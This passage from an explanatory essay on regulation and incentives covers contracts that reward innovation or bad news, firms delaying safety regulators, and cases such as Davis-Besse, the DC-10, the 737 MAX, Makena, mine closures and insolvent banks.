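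Gustavo Manso showed in 2011 that the best contract for encouraging innovation tolerates early failure and rewards later success. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested this with 379 people in a laboratory. Each participant ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe and price. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a good strategy for the business district and mentioned that he had never tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe and price.

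| Participants' pay | Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | Participants at the school in the final period |
|---|---|---|
| 50 francs a period | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from periods 11–20 | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the experiment ends after period 10 if profits are below 800 francs | 47% | 45% |
| The same threat, with 250 francs if the experiment ends early | 59% | 65% |

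Participants on a fixed wage risked nothing by exploring, but they spent less time on their decisions and kept poorer records than participants who would share in later profits. Security therefore worked less well alone than when combined with a later reward.

The threat of termination removed most of the benefit of the third scheme. Participants could reach 800 francs by following the previous manager's advice, so mainly those who experimented risked termination. Ederer and Manso acknowledge that the result depends on this threshold. A target that nobody could reach in the business district might have encouraged exploration.

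The evidence that the 250-franc payment helped is weaker. The final-period figures for the last two groups leave out everyone whose experiment ended early. When Ederer and Manso looked at all participants' locations after ten periods, the payment had no statistically significant effect on who had found the school. It did raise exploration during those periods from 47 to 59 percent of choices, but the increase was barely statistically significant. The payment had no clear effect on how much participants varied their recipes and prices. Participants also had only a few dollars at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would respond to losing a career.

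### Golden parachutes and takeovers

Ederer and Manso call the 250 francs a *golden parachute*, which in business usually means money promised to executives if their company is taken over. If executives resist takeovers to keep their jobs, such payments should make them resist less. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2014), in *Golden Parachutes and the Wealth of Shareholders*, tested this on large American companies from 1990 to 2007.

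In a given year, companies with golden parachutes were about a third more likely to be bought than otherwise similar companies. When they were bought, the buyer's premium over the earlier share price was about four percentage points lower, perhaps because their executives bargained less hard. Shareholders could still expect to gain slightly more from takeovers, because the greater chance of one outweighed the lower premium.

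Parachutes more than two or three years old predicted takeovers about as well as recent ones did. If parachutes were linked to takeovers only because executives who foresaw a takeover asked for one, recent parachutes would probably have been the better predictor. Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that the payments themselves explain at least part of the link.

Yet Bebchuk and colleagues found that, after adjusting for risk, companies that adopted parachutes earned their shareholders about 4.4 percent a year less than companies without them, both around the time of adoption and afterwards. The later shortfall shrank only slightly when they included companies that buyers had acquired at a premium. Executives may have worked less hard once they had less to fear from a takeover, or they may have agreed to sell companies for less than they were worth.

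However, before companies adopted parachutes, their shares were already falling behind by 6.9 percent a year, so some of the later shortfall may be the same decline continuing. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that troubled companies are more likely to adopt parachutes, and don't rule out that some kinds of parachute benefit shareholders. Their study gives good evidence that paying executives reduces their resistance to takeovers, and weaker evidence that the payments cause companies to lose value.

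### When the payment costs more than it saves

In Levitt and Snyder's model, such payments do reward failure, as critics object, but a manager who admits failure still earns less than one who succeeds and more than one who conceals failure. A payment that the manager receives whether or not he was honest doesn't encourage him to admit problems. Suppose, in the last row of the first example, the company also paid 28 to a manager whose finished project failed. With a 40 percent chance of success, he could expect 44.8 by hiding the problem (0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 28), but only 28 by admitting it. Severance pay due after any dismissal has the same weakness.

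The payment can also cost more than the losses it prevents. In the example, extending the reward from projects with a 10 percent chance of success to those with a 40 percent chance saves the company an average of 3 but adds 17.5 to the manager's pay. Extending the reward would be worthwhile only if the profit from success and the loss from failure were both above 875 instead of 150. The company also has little reason to pay for information it can get cheaply in another way. Levitt and Snyder give the example of a bank teller, whom the bank can easily monitor.

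*When and How to Reward Bad News* (Kuvalekar and Ravi, 2018) studies an employee who divides his time between looking for proof that a project will work and looking for proof that it won't. He earns a wage as long as the search continues, so if the reward for bad news is small, he still gains by putting off the search for it. The company should therefore pay him either nothing for bad news or as much as it pays for good news. Paying for bad news may be worthwhile when the project looks promising at the start, because the company will probably not have to pay, but not when the project looks weak. A company that starts many unpromising projects would have to pay often. A generous reward may also lead employees to spend too much time looking for faults.

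Kuvalekar and Ravi leave aside the possibility that an employee invents bad news or sabotages the project. In the first example, a manager with a 90 percent chance of success would not do this for a payment of 28, because he can expect 63 by continuing. But if he also has a job offer worth 40 that he can accept only if the project ends, ending it would bring him 68. The company would then pay him 28 for ending a project with an expected profit of 120.

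## How firms persuade a safety regulator to wait

A safety regulator depends on the firms it regulates for most of its evidence. Drug companies run trials of their own drugs, and nuclear operators inspect their own reactors. A company can pay its managers for reporting bad news, but a regulator usually has nothing to offer a firm for admitting that its product is dangerous. The firm therefore has a lot of control over what the regulator learns and when.

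A firm can use its control over testing to delay a regulator's decision without lying. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) studies a firm that can choose which tests to run and when, but can't hide or falsify the results. The regulator must decide when to take an irreversible step, such as recalling a drug. Neither side knows at first whether the drug is harmful, and the firm wants the regulator to wait longer than she would like.

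### A weak test now or a full test later

Suppose 100 firms each own one plant, and 60 of the plants have a hidden fault, but nobody knows which. A sound plant gives the public a benefit of 1 each year it stays open. A faulty plant does net damage of 1 in the first year and 4 in the second, because the fault grows. Without more information, the regulator would close all 100 plants immediately, since leaving them open for the first year would produce a benefit of 40 and damage of 60.

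The firms can prevent this by immediately running a weak test that catches one in three faulty plants and never fails a sound one. It catches 20 faulty plants, which leaves 40 sound plants and 40 faulty ones. Keeping these open for a year produces a benefit of 40 and damage of 40, so the regulator has no reason to close them. A year later the faults are more dangerous, so the firms need another test, which catches 30 of the remaining 40 faulty plants. The last 10 then do damage of 40, which again equals the benefit from the sound plants.

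The firms release just enough information to stop the regulator from acting, which Orlov and colleagues call "pipetting." As a result, she is no better off than she would be without the tests.

Now suppose the firms could commit to running a perfect test after one year. The regulator would lose 20 in the first year by waiting, but in the second she would gain 40 by keeping only the sound plants open.

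| | Plants open in year 1 | Plants open in year 2 | Net benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator closes all plants at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Firms run a weak test each year | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Firms run a perfect test after year 1 | 100 | 40 | 20 |

Both sides prefer the perfect test to the weak ones, but the firms cannot commit to running it. Once the first year is over, they would rather run a weak test that leaves 50 plants open than a perfect one that leaves 40. The regulator expects this, so she will close the plants unless she sees a test now. Even if a firm could commit, she might be no better off. In Orlov and colleagues' model, when she is close to acting, the promise that is best for the firm delays the perfect test so long that she gains nothing by waiting.

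The promise becomes credible if the firm also has enough to lose. If running a faulty plant in the second year would cost its owner more than closing it, the owner has its own reason to want the perfect test. Orlov and colleagues find that when the firm and the regulator disagree only slightly, the firm says nothing until the date when it would itself choose to act on bad news. It then runs a full test and voluntarily withdraws the product if the result is bad. They suggest that drug companies hire outside research organizations partly to make a promise of future trials believable. If so, outsourced trials should be more informative than in-house ones but come later. Their evidence from drug recalls is only anecdotal.

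*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024), by contrast, presents a model in which a persuader who likes delay can do just as well without being able to commit, although merely telling the decider to keep waiting may not be enough. How much a firm loses by being unable to commit therefore depends on the details of the model.

### When the agent already knows the answer

*Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) considers an agent who knows the truth but can't prove it. In one example, a chief executive has to decide when to shut a plant in a struggling region. The local manager knows more about the plant's prospects but prefers a later closure because he would have to move when it shuts.

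Suppose that the best time to close the plant is equally likely to be any moment in the next ten years, and that the manager would always like to close it two years later than that. The company's loss rises with the square of the gap between the actual and best closing dates. The manager waits until his own preferred date and then tells the chief executive to close the plant. If he does this in year 6, she learns two years late that she should have closed it in year 4. She can't go back, so her best choice is to close it immediately. Since she will follow his advice whenever he gives it, he has no reason to give it at any other time.

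The regulator won't wait indefinitely. If the firm has said nothing by year 8, the best closing date must lie between years 6 and 10. Year 8 is the middle of that range, so she closes the plant then without the firm's advice. If the firm had wanted a delay of five years or more, she would have ignored it from the start and closed the plant in year 5. In a version of Grenadier and colleagues' model where the best date can be arbitrarily late, she always prefers to keep waiting for advice, and the firm reveals everything unless its bias is very large.

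This manager reveals everything at once, while the firms with the weak tests reveal as little as they can. Much of the difference comes from the size of the disagreement. When the disagreement is small, both models give the same result, and the agent in effect chooses the date. When it is large, the manager can't get any delay, because the chief executive knows he would advise her to wait whatever the truth was. A firm with a real test can still get some delay, because its test might produce a bad result. Being able to prove things therefore helps the firm that wants delay, but it may not benefit the regulator at all.

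The findings change when the agent wants the decision sooner. In Grenadier and colleagues' model, a chief executive would not fully trust a manager who was eager to launch a product, because she could still wait after hearing his advice. In Orlov and colleagues' model, such an agent runs every test immediately, because the decision-maker would otherwise wait for the results.

### The Davis-Besse reactor

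In 2001, inspectors found cracks in the metal tubes, or nozzles, that pass through the lid of a reactor at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. A crack running around a nozzle could eventually cause it to shoot out of the lid and let cooling water escape. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, asked the operators of similar plants either to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001, which required a shutdown, or to explain why they could safely wait.

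FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to shut the reactor for refuelling. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes what followed.

The NRC had good reason to suspect cracks at Davis-Besse. All six other reactors by the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that this plant probably did too. The plant's licence prohibited such leaks. But the NRC decided that to order a shutdown on that ground it needed direct proof of a leak, which it could get only by shutting the reactor down. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said that an agency with this standard would probably never order a shutdown.

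NRC staff instead drafted an order on the ground that a hazardous condition might exist. They had no guidance for such an order, so they used the guidance for changes to a plant's licence, which lists five safety principles. In September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only one, and they later doubted that it met even that one. According to a letter published by NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power, the staff's memorandum to the commissioners about issuing the order was dated 21 November.

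At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to dissuade it from issuing it. FirstEnergy replied the next day. It offered to lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, to have a named operator ready to start emergency cooling, and to bring the shutdown forward to 16 February. The NRC accepted within several days and dropped the order. The new date was about seven weeks after the original deadline and about six weeks earlier than FirstEnergy had wanted.

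One NRC official called the measures "window dressing" because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow the growth of cracks over seven weeks. Staff thought the named operator would reduce the risk significantly. After approving the delay, they learned that FirstEnergy planned to add this task to his regular duties.

In March 2002, after the shutdown, workers found cracked nozzles and a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Boric acid in the leaking water had eaten through the steel, probably over several years. Nuclear Engineering International reported that only 6.35 mm of stainless steel remained where 165 mm of carbon steel had been. This lining was not meant to hold the reactor's pressure, and it had begun to bulge. If it had burst and the emergency systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

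The plant had shown warning signs for years. Acid deposits had clogged its air monitors, and workers had to clean its air coolers nine times in 1999. FirstEnergy said it had recognized the individual problems but not their "collective significance", according to Nuclear Engineering International. For more than a decade, mainly because of the cost, the company had also put off a modification that would have made the nozzles easier to inspect. Without it, staff could see the lid only through small openings, and FirstEnergy did not have to report what a better inspection would have found.

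The NRC inspected good performers less, and it considered FirstEnergy one of them. In Sun's model of censorship, evaluators see the least bad news about agents with good reputations because those agents hide it. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's own inspection policy had a similar effect.

FirstEnergy's offer resembled the delayed perfect test in the earlier example, since the inspection would show whether the nozzles had cracked, and the NRC could hold the company to the date. But a regulator can judge such an offer only if it knows roughly how much harm the delay might do. In that example, if faulty plants did damage of 2 instead of 1 in the first year, waiting for the perfect test would leave the public 40 worse off than closing every plant immediately. The NRC's risk estimate left out corrosion. GAO's consultants thought the NRC's staff should have expected it, because it had been found at French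 plants during the previous decade.

### The dispute over the delay

The NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, concluded in December 2002 that the agency had decided to wait largely to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected this conclusion. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, Meserve (2003) wrote for all the commissioners that one of the watchdog's five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". In a letter the day before, he said that the decision was based on a safety judgment, that nobody had known about the corrosion, and that critics were judging with hindsight.

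GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the inspector general's claim. The NRC had kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision, and it took a year to send FirstEnergy its reasons. In the decision rule, officials may have overestimated V, the value of keeping the plant running, or been reluctant to impose a large loss on a company they dealt with regularly, which would raise B. Some facts fit Meserve's account. When managers asked the staff about running the plant until February, some were concerned, but none said that a nozzle was likely to come loose.

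The NRC's risk estimate is harder to reconcile with a careful safety judgment. The NRC put the chance of a cracked nozzle causing a serious loss of cooling water at 1 in 50 a year. It multiplied this by FirstEnergy's estimate that such a leak had a 1 in 370 chance of damaging the core, which gave a core damage risk of about 1 in 18,500 a year. Under its staff's licensing guidance, the NRC would generally reject any change that raised this risk by more than 1 in 100,000 a year. Officials replied that the delay was short and that the NRC had accepted much higher risks at other plants. But GAO calculated that the risk over the seven weeks was also about ten times the limit in the NRC's guidance for relaxing a plant's technical requirements. The NRC disputed GAO's account of which figures it had used.

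GAO concluded that the NRC's decision process lacked credibility, but it didn't say the decision was wrong given what the NRC knew at the time.

### What the NRC changed

GAO made five recommendations, and the NRC refused two. One was to write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, including what evidence would be sufficient. The NRC said its existing rules covered the vast majority of cases and senior managers should decide the rest. The other was to develop a way to assess each operator's safety culture, meaning how far its staff and managers put safety before production. The NRC considered such assessments subjective and too close to managing the plants itself. It was readier to accept criticism of its inspections. When the inspector general reported on the NRC's oversight of the plant during a refuelling shutdown in April 2000, Collins (2004) agreed on behalf of the staff that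 improvements were necessary, in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*.

The NRC has since moved towards GAO's position on safety culture. Its December 2024 *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* lists changes that should help the agency notice sooner when an operator stops putting safety first. It also describes stricter inspections for cracks and better training, but no new guidance on when to order a shutdown. The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, and the company paid another $28 million in a settlement with the Department of Justice.

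The NRC now decides how closely to supervise each reactor by placing it in one of five categories, based on inspection findings and figures that the plants report themselves (GAO, *Nuclear Power*, 2025). It can suspend or revoke the licence of a reactor in the worst category. In June 2025, 91 of the 94 operating reactors were in the best category and the other three were in the second best.

This system responds to problems that somebody has already found. In 2001 Davis-Besse would probably have been in the best category, because none of the NRC's assessments in the two years before the discovery mentioned leaks or corrosion. A regulator that strongly suspects a fault at a well-rated plant still has to decide how much proof it needs, and aviation authorities face the same question when they consider grounding an aircraft.

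### Auditors whom the firm does not choose

Regulators often ask for an independent audit of what a firm reports, but the firm usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports a violation may lose the client. Supervisors who rely on banks' accounts have a similar problem.

The best test of a remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories have to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. In 2013 the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published the results of a two-year experiment there, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group went on choosing and paying its own auditors. In the other, the researchers changed several things together:

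- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but about 59 percent actually did. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. The new rules made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully only under the new ones. This suggests the incentives mattered more than the auditors' honesty or skill.

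The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. If emissions followed a bell curve, this would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations. More truthful reporting would probably have reduced pollution less if the regulator had been unwilling to act on it.

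The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment and central payment remove the auditor's reason to please the factory, but an auditor could still save effort by inventing readings. Back-checks make that risky. They work well for emissions because a second engineer can take the same measurement soon afterwards at little cost. Repeating an inspection of a reactor's lid, however, would keep the plant shut for longer.

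Davis-Besse also had a problem that independence would not have solved. The NRC already had its own inspector at the plant, and during the refuelling shutdown in 2000 he was able to see pictures of rust and boric acid on the reactor's lid, but he didn't recognize what they meant.

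## Burden of proof and appeals in aircraft groundings, drug withdrawals and mine closures

Suppose a regulator suspects that an aircraft has a dangerous fault but needs three months to find out. If it has the fault, leaving it in service for those months will do harm of 100 on average. If it doesn't, grounding it will cost airlines and passengers 10. Where p is the probability of a fault, she should ground the aircraft if

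100p > 10(1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above about 9 percent.

The *burden of proof* is the duty to show that a product is safe or unsafe before the default outcome changes. Suppose flying a faulty aircraft does 100 units of harm to the public and grounding a sound one does 10. Grounding then does less harm on average whenever the chance of a fault is above about 9 percent. Regulators often have to meet a higher standard, as the NRC did when it asked for direct proof of a leak at Davis-Besse. If the regulator has to show that a fault is more likely than not, an aircraft with a 30 percent chance of one stays in service, and the average harm is 30 units instead of the 7 from grounding it. If the manufacturer instead had to show that the chance of a fault was below 9 percent, the same evidence would ground the aircraft.

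### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 came off in flight near Windsor, Ontario. The loss of pressure in the hold made part of the cabin floor collapse onto the control cables, but the crew landed without injury to any of the 67 people on board. The door had looked locked although its latches were not fully closed. According to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, a cargo door had blown off during tests in 1970.

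The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, drafted an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to modify the door. McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, proposed instead to send airlines service bulletins describing the changes and to run its own campaign to get the work done. According to the FAA's history of the case, this approach was unprecedented for such an urgent safety problem. The agency accepted the proposal and never issued the directive.

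According to Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery*, McDonnell Douglas opposed an FAA directive and asked for less fundamental changes. The company gave no official reason, though the magazine suggested that McDonnell Douglas wanted to avoid bad publicity for a new aircraft. The encyclopedia article *DC-10 Case* adds that the FAA then had a duty to promote aviation as well as keep it safe, and that a directive would have helped McDonnell Douglas's rival Lockheed.

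On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door after taking off from Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The manufacturer had recorded fitting a plate to stop anyone forcing the door's handle shut, but investigators found none. Four days later, the FAA ordered airlines to do the work described in the bulletins. It could have issued that order at any time in the previous 20 months.

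The French investigators recommended binding directives for serious risks "whatever the financial repercussions". The FAA accepts that a directive conveys more urgency, but doubts that one would have prevented this crash, because the aircraft's records wrongly showed that the work had been done. This is reasonable, although Time notes that the FAA would have supervised compliance with a directive, and a supervisor might have looked at the door. The draft directive also did not address the cabin floor. American accident investigators had recommended protecting the floor after Windsor, but the FAA did not order airlines to strengthen the floors of large aircraft until 1975.

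### The 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, after an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down. The FAA issued a directive on 7 November telling pilots how to respond, and let the model keep flying. The agency then estimated that MCAS, if left unchanged, could cause 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, FlightGlobal reported. Good Morning America gave that life as about 45 years.

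An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, bringing the deaths in two MAX crashes to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that. The United States was the last country to ground it, on 13 March, according to AVweb. Other countries' regulators could close their own airspace without the FAA's agreement, so Boeing could not keep the MAX flying worldwide by persuading one agency.

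FAA engineers in Seattle had recommended grounding the Boeing 737 MAX sooner because the two crashes looked alike. On 12 March, one of them drafted an estimate that the risk was more than 13 times the FAA's guideline, according to the Reuters report *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. An FAA official said the draft implied a 25 percent chance of another accident within 60 days (MarketBeat, 2023).

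Senior officials wanted detailed flight data before they acted. In their defence, the engineer's estimate was preliminary, and some early data pointed to unrelated causes. According to CNN (2023), the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that waiting "aligned with its typical processes" but called those processes outdated. If the engineer was right, three days of flying carried about a 1.4 percent chance of another crash.

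The FAA's decision after the first crash mattered more, because it left the MAX flying for another 132 days. Fifteen accidents spread evenly over 45 years would mean about an 11 percent chance of an accident in those 132 days. The actual chance was probably lower, because airlines had received only a small part of the eventual fleet. The FAA could reasonably have hoped that its warning to pilots would be enough while Boeing changed MCAS, but the FAA depended on Boeing for much of what it knew about the system.

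Boeing had reason to play down MCAS, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The company had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the older 737, so a requirement for simulator training could have cost it nearly $400 million. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might lead to more demanding certification and training. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful in 2016, and the FAA officials who set training requirements did not find out until after the Lion Air crash.

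After the FAA grounded the MAX, Boeing had to show that the aircraft was safe, and it stayed on the ground for 20 months. Boeing could still influence the evidence, and the Senate Commerce Committee found that the company had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### Makena

In February 2011, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, under accelerated approval. This procedure lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition on early evidence if it runs another trial to confirm the benefit. In the first trial, fewer of the women who received Makena gave birth early, but the trial was not designed to show whether their babies were healthier. The second trial, which enrolled nearly four times as many women, found neither fewer early births nor healthier babies in 2019.

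The law lets the FDA withdraw an accelerated approval when the second trial fails to confirm the benefit, so the agency did not have to prove that the drug Makena was useless. Yet Makena stayed on sale for two and a half years after the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing it. The date of the proposal comes from Witten (2023), *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, and the date of the withdrawal from FDA (2023).

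| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 October 2020 | Drug centre proposes withdrawal |
| 14 October 2020 | Manufacturer asks for a hearing |
| 4 December 2020 | Manufacturer submits its evidence |
| 18 August 2021 | FDA grants the hearing |
| 17–19 October 2022 | Hearing takes place |
| 19 January 2023 | Presiding officer reports |
| 6 April 2023 | FDA withdraws approval |

The manufacturer accounted for only the first two months of the wait for a hearing. The FDA then spent more than eight months deciding to hold one and 14 months preparing for it, partly because the agency had to settle disputes over documents and procedure.

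At the hearing Covis, which by then owned Makena, agreed that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit. It argued that this trial did not invalidate the first because it had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States. Covis had also found signs of a benefit in a group of 87 women at higher risk, using a new measure. It asked to keep selling the drug for such women while it ran another study. The drug centre replied that it had found no benefit in any group chosen before the trial, and that one of Covis's analyses gave a different result when applied to the first trial.

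Covis also said a new study would be easier to run if Makena stayed on the market. Members of the FDA's advisory committee were divided on this. One feared that women would refuse to join a study of a withdrawn drug. The patient representative said that if the drug were on sale, she would find a way to get it, which would make her a poor candidate for a study that might give her a placebo.

The committee voted 15 to 0 that the second trial had not confirmed the benefit, and 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market. Thirteen members voted that the evidence did not show that Makena prevented premature birth, one voted that it did, and one abstained. The member who abstained said that nobody could say it was ineffective either. Another, who voted no, pointed out that studies can never prove that a drug has no effect. If the FDA had borne the burden of proving that Makena had no effect, it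 might never have been able to withdraw the drug.

After the vote, Covis offered to withdraw the drug voluntarily over 21 weeks, according to Pink Sheet's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. The drug centre preferred a formal order, partly because it would remove generic versions at the same time. The FDA made its decision effective immediately.

### Appeals that pay even when they fail

A company that expects to lose can still profit from contesting a withdrawal if its drug stays on sale during the proceedings. Suppose a drug earns its manufacturer 10 a month, the proceedings last 30 months, and contesting costs 60. The manufacturer earns 300 during the proceedings and comes out 240 ahead even if it loses. If the drug instead comes off the market first, and winning it back would be worth 300, the manufacturer will contest the withdrawal only if it has more than a 20 percent chance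 of winning.

Removing the product first therefore discourages weak appeals, but a firm with a good product loses 300 while it waits to prove its case. Shorter proceedings reduce both problems. If they lasted three months, a guilty firm would earn only 30 by stalling, and an innocent one would lose only 30 if the regulator removed its product first.

### Contested citations in mines

In 1977, after explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky killed 23 miners and three inspectors, Congress gave American mine inspectors the power to order miners out of parts of a mine that has a "pattern" of serious violations. Once the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) finds such a pattern, inspectors order miners out of the affected area for each further serious violation. The mine loses this status when a full inspection finds no serious violations, or when 90 days pass without a withdrawal order.

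But in 1990 MSHA adopted a regulation that made its power to declare a pattern of violations hard to use. The agency would count only violations that had become final after any appeal, and it would warn a mine before declaring a pattern. It put no mine in pattern status until 2011, according to Safety+Health.

MSHA's *Pattern of Violations* (2013) shows how appeals weakened the power further. The average time from contesting a citation to a decision rose from 214 days in 2005 to 601 in 2011. Suppose a mine receives ten serious citations a month, and MSHA declares a pattern once it can count 60 in a year. The mine reaches 60 after six months if it accepts its citations, but after 26 months if it contests them all and loses each case 20 months later.

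Each appeal also lengthens the queue for everyone else. Mines contested a much larger number of serious citations after MSHA revised its system of fines in 2007, and the number of citations under appeal grew from about 4,000 at the end of 2005 to nearly 59,000. Larger fines can therefore weaken a regulator if they give firms more reason to appeal and nobody hires more judges.

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine had a very bad safety record, but the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had never placed it in "pattern of violations" status. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *A Victory for American Coal Miners*, the mine's owner, Massey Energy, avoided that status by appealing citations, helped by an MSHA error. The Center campaigns for stricter regulation and thinks a proper rule might have prevented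 the disaster. But MSHA had other powers to close dangerous parts of a mine, so the appeals don't fully explain why Upper Big Branch kept operating.

The 2013 rule lets MSHA count citations as soon as inspectors issue them and ends the formal warning. Mine operators objected that MSHA could shut them down over citations that a judge might later overturn. MSHA replied that the Supreme Court allows an agency to act first and hold a hearing afterwards to protect public safety. An operator that receives a withdrawal order can ask for temporary relief, and a judge's office reviews urgent requests within 72 hours.

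Operators also defended the old warnings. Of the mines that received one between 2007 and 2009 and stayed open, 94 percent cut their rate of serious violations by at least 30 percent. But MSHA had picked these mines when their records were especially bad, so some would have improved anyway. About a fifth worsened enough within roughly two years to qualify for a second warning.

### Have the reforms shortened delay?

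The cases differ in who had to prove what, and in who could act without the regulator's agreement.

| | Burden of proof | Who else could act | Days from warning to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 | FAA had to justify an order | Airlines, by making the changes voluntarily | 633, from the Windsor accident |
| 737 MAX | FAA wanted data linking the crashes | Regulators in other countries | 135 from the first crash to the grounding, 3 from the second |
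| Makena | Manufacturer had to confirm the benefit | Doctors, by not prescribing it | 913, from the proposal to withdraw |
| Upper Big Branch | MSHA had to win any appeals before counting violations | Owner, by closing dangerous areas | No pattern order before the explosion |

In all four cases, the product or mine stayed in use by default. The Makena case took longest, even though the manufacturer had the burden of proof. This was partly because an ineffective drug seems less urgent than a crash. Another reason is that the burden of proof determined only how the case would end, and the drug stayed on sale until then. Some government agencies expire unless legislators renew them. If Makena's approval had expired in a similar way when the second trial failed, the manufacturer would have been the one that needed a quick decision.

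Congress changed the procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals in December 2022, too late to affect Makena. The law replaced the formal hearing with a meeting and a written appeal to the FDA's commissioner or a deputy. It also lets the FDA require a company to start its confirmatory trial before approval. The first drug to go through the new procedure was Pepaxto, a treatment for bone marrow cancer. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in July 2023 and did so about seven months later, in February 2024. Makena's withdrawal took 30 months. However, Pepaxto's manufacturer had already stopped selling the drug in the United States, so the company had less to gain from delay.

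The law doesn't cover drugs with ordinary approval, such as Amgen's Tavneos, which treats a rare disease of the blood vessels. Amgen told the FDA on 28 January 2026 that it would not withdraw the drug voluntarily, according to BioSpace's *Amgen Will Not Heed FDA Request To Withdraw Rare Disease Drug Tavneos*. In April the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing it. The FDA alleges that people running the main trial altered its analysis to make the drug look effective, and has also linked the drug to serious liver injuries. Amgen, which later bought the company that developed Tavneos, maintains that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. On 23 July, Amgen (2026) filed a request for summary judgment or a hearing. The drug can stay on sale while the case continues.

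For mines, the evidence is thinner. MSHA forecast that the 2013 rule would prevent 1,796 injuries over ten years, but the forecast isn't evidence that it did. The rule did change the timing of appeals. MSHA declared a pattern of violations at the Brody mine in West Virginia in October 2013, seven months after the rule took effect, and the owner contested the orders that followed instead of delaying the declaration.

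The FAA acted faster in January 2024, grounding most 737 MAX 9s the day after a panel blew out of one in flight. In 2019, it had grounded the MAX only after a second accident. The FAA also said in 2024 that the timing of the aircraft's return would depend on safety, not speed. But a missing panel is much easier to recognize than a software fault, and the FAA had already been embarrassed by grounding the MAX after other regulators had.

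## Insolvent banks left open, and the rules meant to close them

A bank is *insolvent* when its loans and other assets are worth less than its debts, most of which it owes to depositors. An insolvent bank can keep operating and paying withdrawals for years before outsiders notice. Regulators who know or suspect that a bank is insolvent have often let it stay open.

### Why delay is expensive

Suppose a bank has made loans worth 105, using 95 from depositors and 10 from its owners. Many borrowers then get into trouble, and the loans fall in value to 90. If the regulator closes the bank now and sells the loans, depositors are 5 short. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers the shortfall, up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank.

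Suppose the regulator waits a year. The owners have already lost their 10, so they have nothing more to lose by taking risks. They put the bank's money into a property scheme with a 20 percent chance of raising the value of the bank's assets by 20 and an 80 percent chance of lowering it by 10.

| | Close now | Wait, scheme succeeds (20%) | Wait, scheme fails (80%) | Average from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
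| Value of assets | 90 | 110 | 80 | 86 |
| Owners receive | 0 | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Insurer pays | 5 | 0 | 15 | 12 |

The scheme is a bad investment because it lowers the average value of the assets by 4, but the owners still gain 3 and the insurer loses another 7. Economists call this *gambling for resurrection*. The owners of a healthy bank would turn the scheme down, because if the loans were still worth 105, it would reduce their stake from 10 to an average of 6.

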